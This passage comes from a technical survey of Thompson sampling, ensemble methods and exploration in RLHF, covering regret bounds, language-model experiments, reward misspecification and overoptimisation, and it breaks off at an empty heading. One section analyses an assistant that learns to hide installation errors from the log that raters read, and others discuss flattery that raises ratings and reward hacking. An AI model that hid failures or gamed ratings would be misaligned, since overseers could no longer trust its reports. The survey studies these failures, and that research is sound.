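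When the arms are independent, much less computation can be enough. Eric Mazumdar and co-authors showed in 2020 that a fixed number of Langevin steps per round suffices if each run starts where the last one ended. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to one step per reward, with effective step sizes that shrink as the arm is played more. The method's worst-case regret is $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, again for log-concave and smooth models. It draws from a normal distribution around a running estimate, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of plays. The proof therefore requires the estimate to approach the truth at the usual rate, but the draws don't have to match the posterior.

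A neural network's posterior is generally not log-concave. Swapping two hidden units in a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so if the layer has 50 units, almost every setting of the weights has $50!$ (about $3\times10^{64}$) equivalent versions. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) replaces log-concavity with the log-Sobolev inequality, a weaker condition under which Langevin samplers still converge quickly, and obtains sublinear regret for reinforcement learning. It also reviews earlier work and concludes that approximate samplers generally lack regret guarantees.

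### How many models does an ensemble need?

Xiuyuan Lu and Benjamin Van Roy introduced ensemble sampling in *Ensemble Sampling* (2017). Each model in the ensemble starts from its own random parameter and trains on the observed rewards plus its own fixed random noise. In each round, the learner picks a model at random and plays the best action under it. If rewards were linear and the actions were fixed in advance, each model would be an exact posterior draw. In practice, the learner reuses the same draws, and those draws also determine which data it collects.

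This dependence makes the method hard to analyse. *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) lists the original proof as incorrect. *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* (2022) bounded the Bayesian regret, but with an ensemble that grows in proportion to the horizon, which defeats the purpose. *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* (2023) gave the first bound for a small ensemble, and *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles* (Hwang and Oh, 2026) has the smallest ensemble so far. The table omits constants, as well as logarithmic factors in the regret.

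| Result | Models in the ensemble | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| *An Analysis of Ensemble Sampling* | $KT/d$ | As for exact Thompson sampling, averaged over the prior |
| *Ensemble sampling for linear bandits* | $d\ln T$ | $d^{5/2}\sqrt T$, worst case |
| Janz and colleagues | $d\ln T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, worst case |
| Hwang and Oh | $d\ln d + d\ln\ln T$ | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$, worst case |

The proof by Janz and colleagues requires that, at all times and in every direction, at least a tenth of the models overshoot the current estimate by the full width of the confidence region. It does not compare the ensemble with a posterior. To meet the requirement, they scale the noise to 40 times that width and use at least $2{,}000\,d\ln(T/\delta)$ models. For 10 features, 10,000 rounds and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 276,000 models, or about 28 per round. The constant 2,000 is probably far larger than necessary.

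The number of models $m$ does have to grow with $d$, however. Suppose the actions form the unit ball. Each action then points in the same direction as the parameter of the model that chose it, and each new parameter is a linear combination of past actions and starting parameters, so every model stays in the subspace spanned by the $m$ starting parameters. If $m\le d/2$, some true parameter of length 1 has at most half of its squared length in that subspace. The learner's reward is then at most $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$, while the best action earns 1, so the learner loses at least 0.29 in every round.

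Hwang and Oh redraw all the noise whenever the precision in some direction has doubled since the last redraw. With 10 features, 10,000 rounds and their smallest regularisation, this happens fewer than 40 times. The proof only has to control the ensemble over the short periods between redraws, which is why $T$ enters through $\ln\ln T$. If each round offers $K$ actions that don't depend on the learner's behaviour, the regret is also at most of order $d\sqrt{T\ln K}$, which is lower when $K$ is much smaller than $e^d$.

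### A theorem for nonlinear models

In May 2026, Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, proved a bound for networks of ordinary width, without treating them as almost linear. In each round, the learner draws fresh random weights $\theta_0$ and trains the network by minimising

$$\frac{\lambda_t}{2}\,\|g_\theta-g_{\theta_0}\|^2 + \sum_{i}\ell\big(g_\theta(x_i),y_i\big),$$

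where $g_\theta$ is the network's output function, $\ell$ a loss such as squared error, and the norm comes from a kernel. It then plays the point where the trained network is highest. The first term keeps the network close to its random starting function wherever there are few data, and this is the only source of exploration.

The proof requires that starting weights close to the truth turn up often enough. In those rounds the trained network picks the true optimum, and repeated visits there reduce the uncertainty. The penalty $\lambda_t$ must grow slightly faster than $\ln t$, so that noise does not overwhelm a good start. With high probability, regret is then of order

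$$\sqrt T\,(\ln T)^{\zeta+q(1+d_{\mathrm{eff}}/4)},$$

where $q>1$ sets the growth of the penalty, $\zeta>0$ depends on how bad unlucky starting weights can be, and $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ measures how quickly good starts become rare as we demand more closeness. For typical random weights, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is at most the number of weights. Even if it were only 100, the logarithmic factor would exceed $10^{24}$ at 10,000 rounds.

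The theorem also requires smooth activation functions, a finite set of options with a single best one, a true reward function that the network can represent exactly, and training that finds the exact minimum. Oliveira tested the idea with a small network on 41 points, running it for 300 rounds. Most of the ten runs returned to the best point repeatedly, but some rarely or never reached it.

### The distance to a language-model reward model

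A reward model built on a large language model meets few of these conditions. The theorems for approximate posteriors above assume numerical rewards, but raters supply comparisons. Nobody can check the $\alpha$-divergences or the total variation distance directly, because that would require the exact posterior. Uniform exploration is also useless, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

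Training also changes the features from which the model computes its score. The proofs for linear rewards rely on a limit to how many times the learner can be very uncertain about a fixed direction. If the features change, an answer that raters have already judged can get a new feature vector that points in a direction with hardly any data. The limit then no longer holds, and uncertainty estimates based on the old features may be too low or too high.

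Oliveira's theorem allows the network's features to change because it treats the network as a whole. But it requires the learner to retrain the whole network from new random weights in every round, whereas developers start from one pretrained language model and train it briefly.

Developers could instead freeze the language model and train only the last layer. The features would then be fixed, but the linear theorems would apply only if people's utility were linear in those features. The last layer commonly has 4,096 inputs. At that size, if answers could have features pointing in any direction, regret could still grow linearly with an ensemble of 2,048 models or fewer. Experiments on language models use far fewer.

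## What do experiments on language models show?

Researchers who test these methods on language models mostly represent uncertainty about the reward with ensembles of 10 to 100 small networks. They usually measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the trained model's answer beats a baseline answer. In three sets of experiments, learners that used uncertainty to choose their questions needed between a half and a tenth as many labels as learners that did not. In two later sets, similar rules for choosing questions did no better than picking pairs at random, or did worse.

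### One network, many reward functions

An ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, so Thompson sampling has nothing to sample. An epistemic neural network (ENN) takes an extra input, the epistemic index $z$, and gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score $r(y \mid x, z)$. Each value of $z$ gives one plausible reward function. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) defines the index as a draw from a fixed reference distribution. An ensemble of $K$ networks is the special case in which $z$ is drawn uniformly from the whole numbers 1 to $K$ and selects the network that provides the score. With an ENN, Thompson sampling draws $z$ at random instead of sampling from the posterior.

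Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, judge such networks by their joint predictions about several outcomes. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B. Raters may really be split, or nearly all of them may prefer the same answer, but the model can't predict which. In the second case, A might have a 90% chance under half of the index values and a 10% chance under the other half. The predicted probability that two raters both choose A is then $\tfrac12(0.81+0.01) = 41\%$, compared with 25% if raters are known to be split. The learner can expect to find out much by asking raters only in the second case.

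The members of an ensemble must also keep making different predictions where data are scarce. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) start each member from its own random weights and penalise changes from those weights. After 40,000 comparisons, their ENN predicted single choices about as well as an ordinary reward model, but predicted the joint outcomes of several choices much better.

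### A tenth of the queries

Dwaracherla and colleagues used Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, to generate 100 candidate answers to each prompt. They compared four rules for choosing which two to show to a rater:

- Passive exploration takes two answers at random, which is the usual practice.
- Boltzmann exploration uses an ordinary reward model and picks answers with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. It worked best when the temperature $\tau$ was low, so that it mostly chose high-scoring answers.
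- Infomax calculates the predicted chance that one answer beats another under 30 draws of the index, and picks the pair for which this chance varies most.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two indices and takes the best answer under each. If both draws lead to the same answer, it redraws the second index up to 30 times and then picks the second answer at random.

The ENN was an ensemble of ten networks, each with two layers of 128 units, that took Gemini Nano's final-layer features as input. Larger ensembles brought little improvement. Gemini Nano stayed fixed throughout. In the test, the learner generated 100 answers to a new prompt and chose the one with the highest predicted reward, which was then compared with an ordinary Gemini Nano answer.

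Double Thompson sampling matched the win rate that passive exploration reached after 30,000 queries, using about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept refining its estimates for answers it had already identified as poor.

For one prompt, the simulated rater preferred the first of two answers 57.5% of the time. The Boltzmann and Thompson learners both favoured the second answer at some point, but the Thompson learner's confidence interval still included the possibility that the first was better. After 40,000 queries, the Thompson learner had switched to favouring the first answer, while the Boltzmann learner had not.

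This algorithm has the same name as Wu and Liu's, but it leaves out the confidence limits that their proof relies on, so their regret bound does not apply to it. It also never compares an answer with itself, so its cumulative regret keeps growing as long as the second answer is worse than the best one.

### Twenty thousand labels instead of 200,000

In the 2024 experiment, the learner could only choose among answers that a fixed model produced. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained the language model as well, starting from a version of Google's Gemma with nine billion parameters. Their learner works through 200,000 prompts in batches of 64. For each batch:

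1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each prompt.
2. An ENN with 100 members predicts, for each of the 120 possible pairs, the chance that one answer beats the other. The learner selects the pair for which this prediction varies most across the members.
3. A simulated rater chooses between the two answers.
4. The learner updates its main reward model, then the 100 members, and then the policy.

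Each member combines a fixed random network with a trained one, and together they add less than 5% to the size of the reward model.

For one prompt, the task was to say whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between them would reveal almost nothing. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

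This is information-directed exploration, not Thompson sampling. The learner uses the ensemble only to choose questions, and it trains the policy on the main reward model's single estimate rather than on a randomly drawn reward function. The selection rule is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. Asghari and colleagues did not include double Thompson sampling in their comparison, so they do not show which would do better here. Infomax may waste fewer questions in this setting because the policy keeps improving and produces fewer poor answers.

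The comparison method, offline RLHF, collects all its labels before training, on answers from the initial model. The exploring learner needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000.

Asghari and colleagues also project that the gain would reach a factor of 1,000 at one million labels. This is an extrapolation. To each method's win rate after $n$ labels they fitted the curve

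$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$. If the exploring learner has exponent $b_1$ and offline RLHF has exponent $b_2$, setting the curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to $n^{b_1/b_2-1}$. For it to rise from 10 at 20,000 labels to 1,000 at a million, $b_1$ must be about 2.2 times $b_2$. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230.

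The projection also extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as offline RLHF received in the experiment. The formula assumes that win rates keep rising towards 100%, but all the curves in the 2024 experiment seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

### Online training or exploration?

The exploring learner differs from offline RLHF in more than how it chooses answers to compare, so Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate methods. Periodic RLHF collects 25,600 labels at a time on answers from its latest policy, then retrains from scratch. Online RLHF updates the reward model and policy after every batch, as the exploring learner does, but picks two of the 16 answers at random for comparison.

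The difference between online RLHF and the exploring learner isolates the effect of exploration fairly well. The exploring learner's main reward model also has a larger final part, but enlarging that part did not help the other methods. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and exploration each bring large gains, but they show the separate gains only as curves, and their tenfold figure is for the two combined.

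The gain from online over offline RLHF is harder to interpret, because it includes the effects of two other changes as well as the benefit of fresh answers. First, offline RLHF trains its policy on random pairs of answers, whereas the online method also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16. Second, the online method adds an "affirmative nudge". Each policy update makes an answer more or less likely according to its predicted chance of beating the other answer, minus 1/2, and the nudge adds a small positive constant to that number. Without the nudge, performance collapsed after a certain number of batches. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier policy prevented the collapse but led to worse results.

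### The same simulator labels and judges

Both teams used a simulator instead of human labellers. The simulator is a reward model that they built on a much larger Gemini model and trained on real human choices. It scores both answers and draws a choice from the Bradley–Terry model.

This is a demanding test in some respects. The learner's reward model is too small to reproduce the simulator's scores exactly, so the experiments include one kind of misspecification. The simulator's choices are also noisy. When Dwaracherla and colleagues gave their simulator the same question twice, its two answers matched only 62% of the time on average, as they would if raters were split 74 to 26. On held-out data, the simulator's predictions matched about 75% of real human choices.

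But every simulated choice follows a single utility function and a logistic curve, as most of the theorems assume. The simulator cannot produce cyclic preferences, and its utility function never changes. The same simulator also scores the finished model, so the results cannot reveal a mismatch with what real people want. If the simulator overrates a certain style of answer, a learner that discovers this quickly gets a higher win rate, which is then counted as more efficient learning.

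*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) shows how misleading a win rate can be when the same model labels the training data and judges the results. Lee and colleagues trained language models on labels from several automatic judges and also tested them on seven standard benchmarks. With the weakest judge, a small model called DeBERTa, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons while their benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10%. Asghari and colleagues use a far stronger simulator, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the effect may be much smaller in their work, but they do not report a comparable check.

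### When two good answers teach too little

Thompson sampling tends to show raters two answers that are both likely to be good. This keeps regret low but may not produce the best training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, an ensemble of 20 networks and a budget of 50,000 queries. They compared three rules for choosing the pair on the smallest model. The first takes the best answer under each of two random draws. The second pairs the best answer under one draw with the answer for which the predicted outcome is most uncertain. The third picks the most uncertain pair.

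Raters saw the best answers during learning under the first rule and the worst under the third. The second rule produced the best final model, and the two-draw rule produced the worst. These results match the distinction between cumulative and simple regret. A company that asks its users for feedback cares about every answer it shows them, while one that pays annotators cares mainly about the final model.

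Dwaracherla and colleagues had found the opposite order for final performance, with double Thompson sampling ahead of infomax. One likely reason is that they used the labels only to train a reward model, whereas Liu and colleagues trained the policy directly on the labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues mainly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They argue that each pair changes the policy less when its answers are similarly good.

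Label noise adds to the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers differ in utility by 0.2, about 45 labels in 100 favour the worse one and push the policy in the wrong direction. If they differ by 3, only about 5 do. Evenly matched pairs are, however, the most informative for estimating utilities.

With the second rule, Liu and colleagues' full method needed two to five times fewer queries than online training on random pairs. Some of this gain came from artificial labels, because after the first 1,000 samples the ensemble itself labelled about 30% of the training pairs. On the smallest model, exploration helped without these labels, and adding them helped further. The method also outperformed the others tested when GPT-4o-mini replaced the usual judge, a reward model with no randomness, although the results were noisier.

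Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found a clearer failure. They collected answers to each prompt from 30 open-weight language models, used an ensemble to choose two answers, and had a large language model judge them. They trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The table shows the change in the policy's average score on four benchmarks and in the reward model's score on RewardBench 2. They treat differences below 0.008 for the policy and 0.02 for the reward model as noise.

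| How the pair is chosen | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest optimistic gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Large model's answer against small model's, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures. It found good answers, but Melikidze and colleagues conclude that the pairs lacked the contrast that training needs. Their reverse version pairs the best answer under one draw with the worst answer under another. The policy scored higher when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than on 60,000 random ones.

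The result depends partly on the training method. Ordinary double Thompson sampling did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, but only with large datasets. The method in the last row of the table uses no labels and always treats the answer from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters as better than the answer from one with 0.6 billion. It gave the best policy, so a higher score on these benchmarks need not mean that the policy has learned more about anyone's preferences.

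### When random pairs are enough

Oh and colleagues found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Their selection rule first picks the prompts for which the policy's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, even with judges from the GPT-5 family, and each cycle of questions and updates took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

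The rule did help in one fragile case. Some runs that trained Gemma-2B to be harmless using random pairs collapsed, and benchmark accuracy fell by 9.6 points on average with one judge. With active selection, accuracy stayed almost unchanged.

This rule is not Thompson sampling and uses no ensemble, so the result does not contradict the gains that Liu and colleagues or Asghari and colleagues report. Oh and colleagues suggest that the current policy's own answers are already informative enough for random pairs to work well. That may also explain why choosing pairs with a large predicted gap helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues. Melikidze and colleagues used answers from 30 different models, which vary far more in quality than answers from one.

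The quality of the uncertainty estimates may matter too. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common ways of estimating uncertainty in reward models and finds that the model's size and initialisation have the greatest effect on performance. It also concludes that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices.

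## Does low regret on the learned reward mean low regret on what people want?

Low regret on the learned reward implies low regret on what people want, but only up to an error that more labels of the same kind cannot remove. All the guarantees for comparisons concern $f$, the utility that explains raters' choices. Let $u$ be the utility that people would assign on reflection and with full information. With real raters, $f$ and $u$ can differ, but they are identical by construction when one simulator both labels the answers and judges the results, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiment.

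### What a mismatch can cost

Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to every utility, so such a constant should not count as a mismatch. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest number for which some constant $c$ gives $|u(a)-f(a)-c|\le\varepsilon$ for every action $a$. It equals half the distance between the largest and smallest values of $u-f$. If $a_u$ is the best action under $u$, then for any action $a$

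$$u(a_u)-u(a) \le \big[f(a_u)+c+\varepsilon\big]-\big[f(a)+c-\varepsilon\big] = f(a_u)-f(a)+2\varepsilon.$$

Since $f(a_u)$ is at most the highest value of $f$, adding up the rounds gives

$$R_T(u) \le R_T(f) + 2\varepsilon T.$$

The inequality holds in every run and for every algorithm. It also holds when the learner shows two actions per round and averages their shortfalls.

The extra term can be almost fully incurred with only two actions. Suppose A is better than B by just under 0.1, but the labels understate A by 0.05 and overstate B by 0.05. B is then slightly better under $f$. A learner that always plays B has no regret on $f$, but with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 10,000 rounds its regret on $u$ is almost $2\times0.05\times10{,}000=1{,}000$. More data only strengthen the evidence for B. If A's true lead is 0.08, B leads by 0.02 under $f$, and after a million comparisons the estimate of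 B's lead is about ten standard errors above zero.

The linear term does not always appear. If the best action under $u$ beats every other action by more than $2\varepsilon$, it is also the best under $f$, and a learner with low regret on $f$ settles on it.

### Misspecified Gaussian processes

A term linear in $T$ also appears in Gaussian-process bandits when the reward function lies outside the learner's model. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, consider rewards that differ by up to $\varepsilon$ from a function with bounded kernel norm. One version of their problem matches the case of $f$ and $u$. The learner's regret depends on the smooth function, but every reward it sees also contains a fixed, unknown error between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ that depends on the action. Up to constants, their bound is

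$$\gamma_T\sqrt T + \varepsilon T\sqrt{\gamma_T}.$$

They also show that a loss of order $\varepsilon T$ is unavoidable in general.

The factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ arises because the posterior mean is a weighted sum of past rewards, so errors in those rewards can add up. After $t$ rounds, these errors can move the mean by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{t/\lambda}$ posterior standard deviations, and Bogunovic and Krause's UCB method widens its confidence bounds by this amount. The standard deviations at the points played add up to about $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, and multiplying this sum by $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ gives the second term. The simpler bound of $2\varepsilon T$ has no such factor because it assumes the learner already has low regret on $f$, which is hard to achieve when the model cannot represent $f$.

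*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) removes the factor for many kernels. Its algorithm divides the region into smaller parts and fits each separately, so an error in one part cannot distort estimates elsewhere. Regret is then of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}+\varepsilon T$, up to logarithms. The linear term remains, and neither paper covers Thompson sampling. Informative data can correct a wrong prior, which can also cause linear regret, but here the error is in the data themselves.

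### Why labels and values differ

Raters often see only part of what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that a rater reads. For illustration, let a successful installation be worth 1, a visible failure $-1$, a hidden failure $-2$ and not trying 0, and let half of all attempts succeed. Trying without hiding errors is then worth 0 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth $-0.5$.

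A rater who sees an empty log cannot tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If the rater thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, the empty log seems to be worth $-0.4$. Hiding errors then appears to be worth $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-0.4)=0.3$, more than trying openly, so the learner learns from the comparisons to hide them. It keeps doing so unless raters suspect a hidden failure at least half the time. Exploration does not help, because no action shows the rater what happened.

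Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where what raters see is a fixed function of what happened. If RLHF selects a policy that isn't truly optimal over one that is, even with unlimited comparisons, the selected policy must do at least one of two things. It leads raters to overestimate it more than they overestimate the optimal policy, as in the example, or it gives up true value so that raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the optimal policy. An assistant would do the second by printing a long log that the user dislikes, just to prove that it did the work.

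Raters also have internal states that affect their judgements, such as growing annoyance as they read a text. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) models these states and proves regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for optimistic methods, provided that the interaction so far determines the state through an unknown rule from a known class. Hidden states therefore need not cause linear regret on the rater's satisfaction, but that satisfaction may still differ from $u$. For example, if a flattering opening makes readers lenient, the learner will correctly learn that flattery raises ratings, even if it does not raise $u$.

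Pooling raters who disagree creates another mismatch. Suppose 60% of raters give A a utility 2 higher than B, and the other 40% give B a utility 5 higher than A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins

$$0.6\times0.881+0.4\times0.007\approx53\%$$

of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted utility favours A by about 0.12. Average utility favours B by 0.8, because the labels barely register how strongly the minority feels. If average utility is the right standard, a learner that settles on A loses 0.8 per round.

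When no single utility function explains the pooled choices, the fitted $f$ also depends on which questions the learner asks. In the earlier example with five arms, arm 1 narrowly beats every other arm, while arm 2 loses only to arm 1 and always beats the rest. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of every pair ranks arm 2 first, because arm 2 wins more often overall. If the learner mostly compares arms 1 and 2, the fitted model ranks arm 1 first.

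Even a single rater may not follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Lang and colleagues regard the assumption that raters do as optimistic, and call it false in practice. If a rater follows the curve 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, they reject an answer that is worse than an ordinary one by 5 about 94% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit then infers a difference of only 2.8, while a true difference of 0.4 shrinks much less, to 0.36. This can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a cautious policy always loses 0.4 relative to ordinary answers, and a bold one loses 5 on a tenth of prompts and gives ordinary answers on the rest. The cautious policy is better under $u$, with an average loss of 0.4 against 0.5, but the bold policy appears better under the fitted utility, with a loss of 0.28 against 0.36.

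A bias shared equally by both options is harmless because it cancels in the comparison, as when a rater in a good mood adds 0.3 to each of two answers. But if the rater always adds 0.3 to the longer answer, the bias remains, and the learner may lose up to 0.3 in every round.

*Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* applies the same cancellation to numerical scores. Suppose each score contains an unknown bias $b$ that does not depend on the action. The learner picks two actions, tosses a fair coin and scores only one of them. It records twice the score if it tested the first action, and minus twice the score if it tested the second. The average of the recorded number is

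$$\big(f(x_1)+b\big)-\big(f(x_2)+b\big)=f(x_1)-f(x_2).$$

The recorded number is noisier than the score, but regret can stay sublinear even if a bounded bias affects every round.

### A reward model fitted once

A reward model $\hat f$ fitted to a fixed set of comparisons has estimation errors, in addition to any difference between $f$ and $u$. An online learner can correct such errors because it keeps collecting comparisons on the answers it overrates. With fixed data, the policy can keep moving towards answers that $\hat f$ overrates. The learned score then keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

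Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. A "gold" reward model with six billion parameters played the part of the raters, so $f$ and $u$ were the same and any loss came from $\hat f$. They trained smaller models on its choices and optimised against those. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold reward closely followed

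$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold reward rose and fell in a similar way. More comparisons raised the peak, but below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance.

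The true reward can fall only if $\hat f$ has large errors on some answers that rarely appear at first. Ordinary random error would slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it. Suppose $\hat f$ were the true reward plus independent normal noise with the same variance as the true reward. An answer scoring 2 above average would then be better by 1 on average, and one scoring 4 above would be better by 2, so the true reward would rise half as fast as $\hat f$.

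A calculation based on an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reproduces the rise and fall. Three answers have initial probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned score is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, which is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others. The scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer scores highest. The table shows the KL-regularised policy for these scores, where a larger $\eta$ again means a weaker penalty.

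| Strength of optimisation $\eta$ | Probability of the third answer | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 20 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 50 | 86% | 0.47 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.40 |

Moderate optimisation mostly shifts probability from the second answer to the first, which is a real improvement. Strong optimisation finds the error.

Whether optimising a learned reward raises the true reward at first depends on where the learned reward's errors lie. In the small model of *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), one learned score overrates outputs that are rare at first. As this score is optimised, the true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then drops to 0.40. Another score makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares scores that reverse the order of the best answers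 with scores that reverse the order of the worst. It concludes that overoptimisation arises mainly from errors among high-scoring answers. A reward model that predicts people's choices well on ordinary answers can therefore still be a poor target for strong optimisation.

The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports it with direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model, and with methods that only select among generated answers.

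### How far can the data support optimisation?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how strongly developers should optimise, given $M$ comparisons. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a given prompt makes a share $p$ of the answers relevant. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $D$, its expected gain in true reward is at most

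$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the average. The formula suggests letting the divergence grow roughly as $\ln(pM)$, since moving further from the reference has no support in the data. With $p=1$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%, from $3.77\sigma$ to $5.16\sigma$.

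Aouad and colleagues tested this range of $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest model without label noise, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and a curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%. These results hardly distinguish the two, but clearly rule out growth in proportion to $\sqrt M$ or $M$. The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, and that the pairs compared don't depend on people's earlier choices. It therefore does not apply to a Thompson learner, which uses those choices to select new pairs.

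### Why fixed data call for caution

Suppose $|\hat f(a)-f(a)|\le w(a)$ for every action, where $w(a)$ is the width of a confidence interval. A UCB learner plays the action $a_t$ with the highest $\hat f+w$, and its regret in that round is at most $2w(a_t)$. This width shrinks if each play brings a new label, but with fixed data it stays the same, so optimism can make the learner keep playing an action forever even though almost nothing is known about it.

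A pessimistic learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest $\hat f-w$. Then

$$f(\hat a) \ge \hat f(\hat a)-w(\hat a) \ge \hat f(a^*)-w(a^*) \ge f(a^*)-2w(a^*),$$

so the shortfall is at most $2w(a^*)$. This is small if the data cover the best action well, however little they reveal about the others. According to Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu and co-authors proved in 2023 that a policy trained on the plain Bradley–Terry fit can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the right answers.

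Suppose one action has an estimated utility of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has an estimated utility of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the two posteriors are normal and independent, Thompson sampling picks the second action about 46% of the time. Picking it is useful when the next label will correct the learner, but only adds risk if no label will follow.

Pessimism guards against the worst case. If the prior and the choice model are correct, each action's expected true reward equals its posterior mean, so choosing the action with the highest exact posterior mean maximises expected utility and does not cause overoptimisation on average. Aouad and colleagues use this fact in their proofs. But developers' reward models are not exact posterior means.

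Other work applies pessimism by optimising the lowest score from several reward models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward model as an uncertain objective and applies robust optimisation. None of these methods protects against a difference between $f$ and $u$. If every rater favours long answers, the confidence interval narrows around a utility function that also favours long answers.

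### If preferences change

Nearly all the regret theorems assume that $f$ stays fixed, and Thompson sampling adapts slowly when $f$ changes. Suppose arm A is known to succeed half the time, and arm B has succeeded in 30 of 100 plays. B's posterior is Beta(31, 71), so the learner tries B about once in 36,000 rounds. If B's success rate now rises to 0.7, there is a 76% chance that the learner will not try B in the next 10,000 rounds. It would then get 2,000 fewer successes, on average, than if it had played B every time.

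The learner can discount old data so that it keeps checking whether preferences have changed. But if it relies on a fixed amount of recent data, it keeps testing inferior actions at a constant rate, so its regret grows linearly even when preferences are stable.

The system's answers may also change what raters want. Kausik and colleagues' model lets a rater's state change within an episode according to a fixed rule, but does not let changes carry over from one episode to the next. If they do carry over, regret has no fixed standard, because an action can improve its later ratings by altering the rater.

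### If mistakes are permanent

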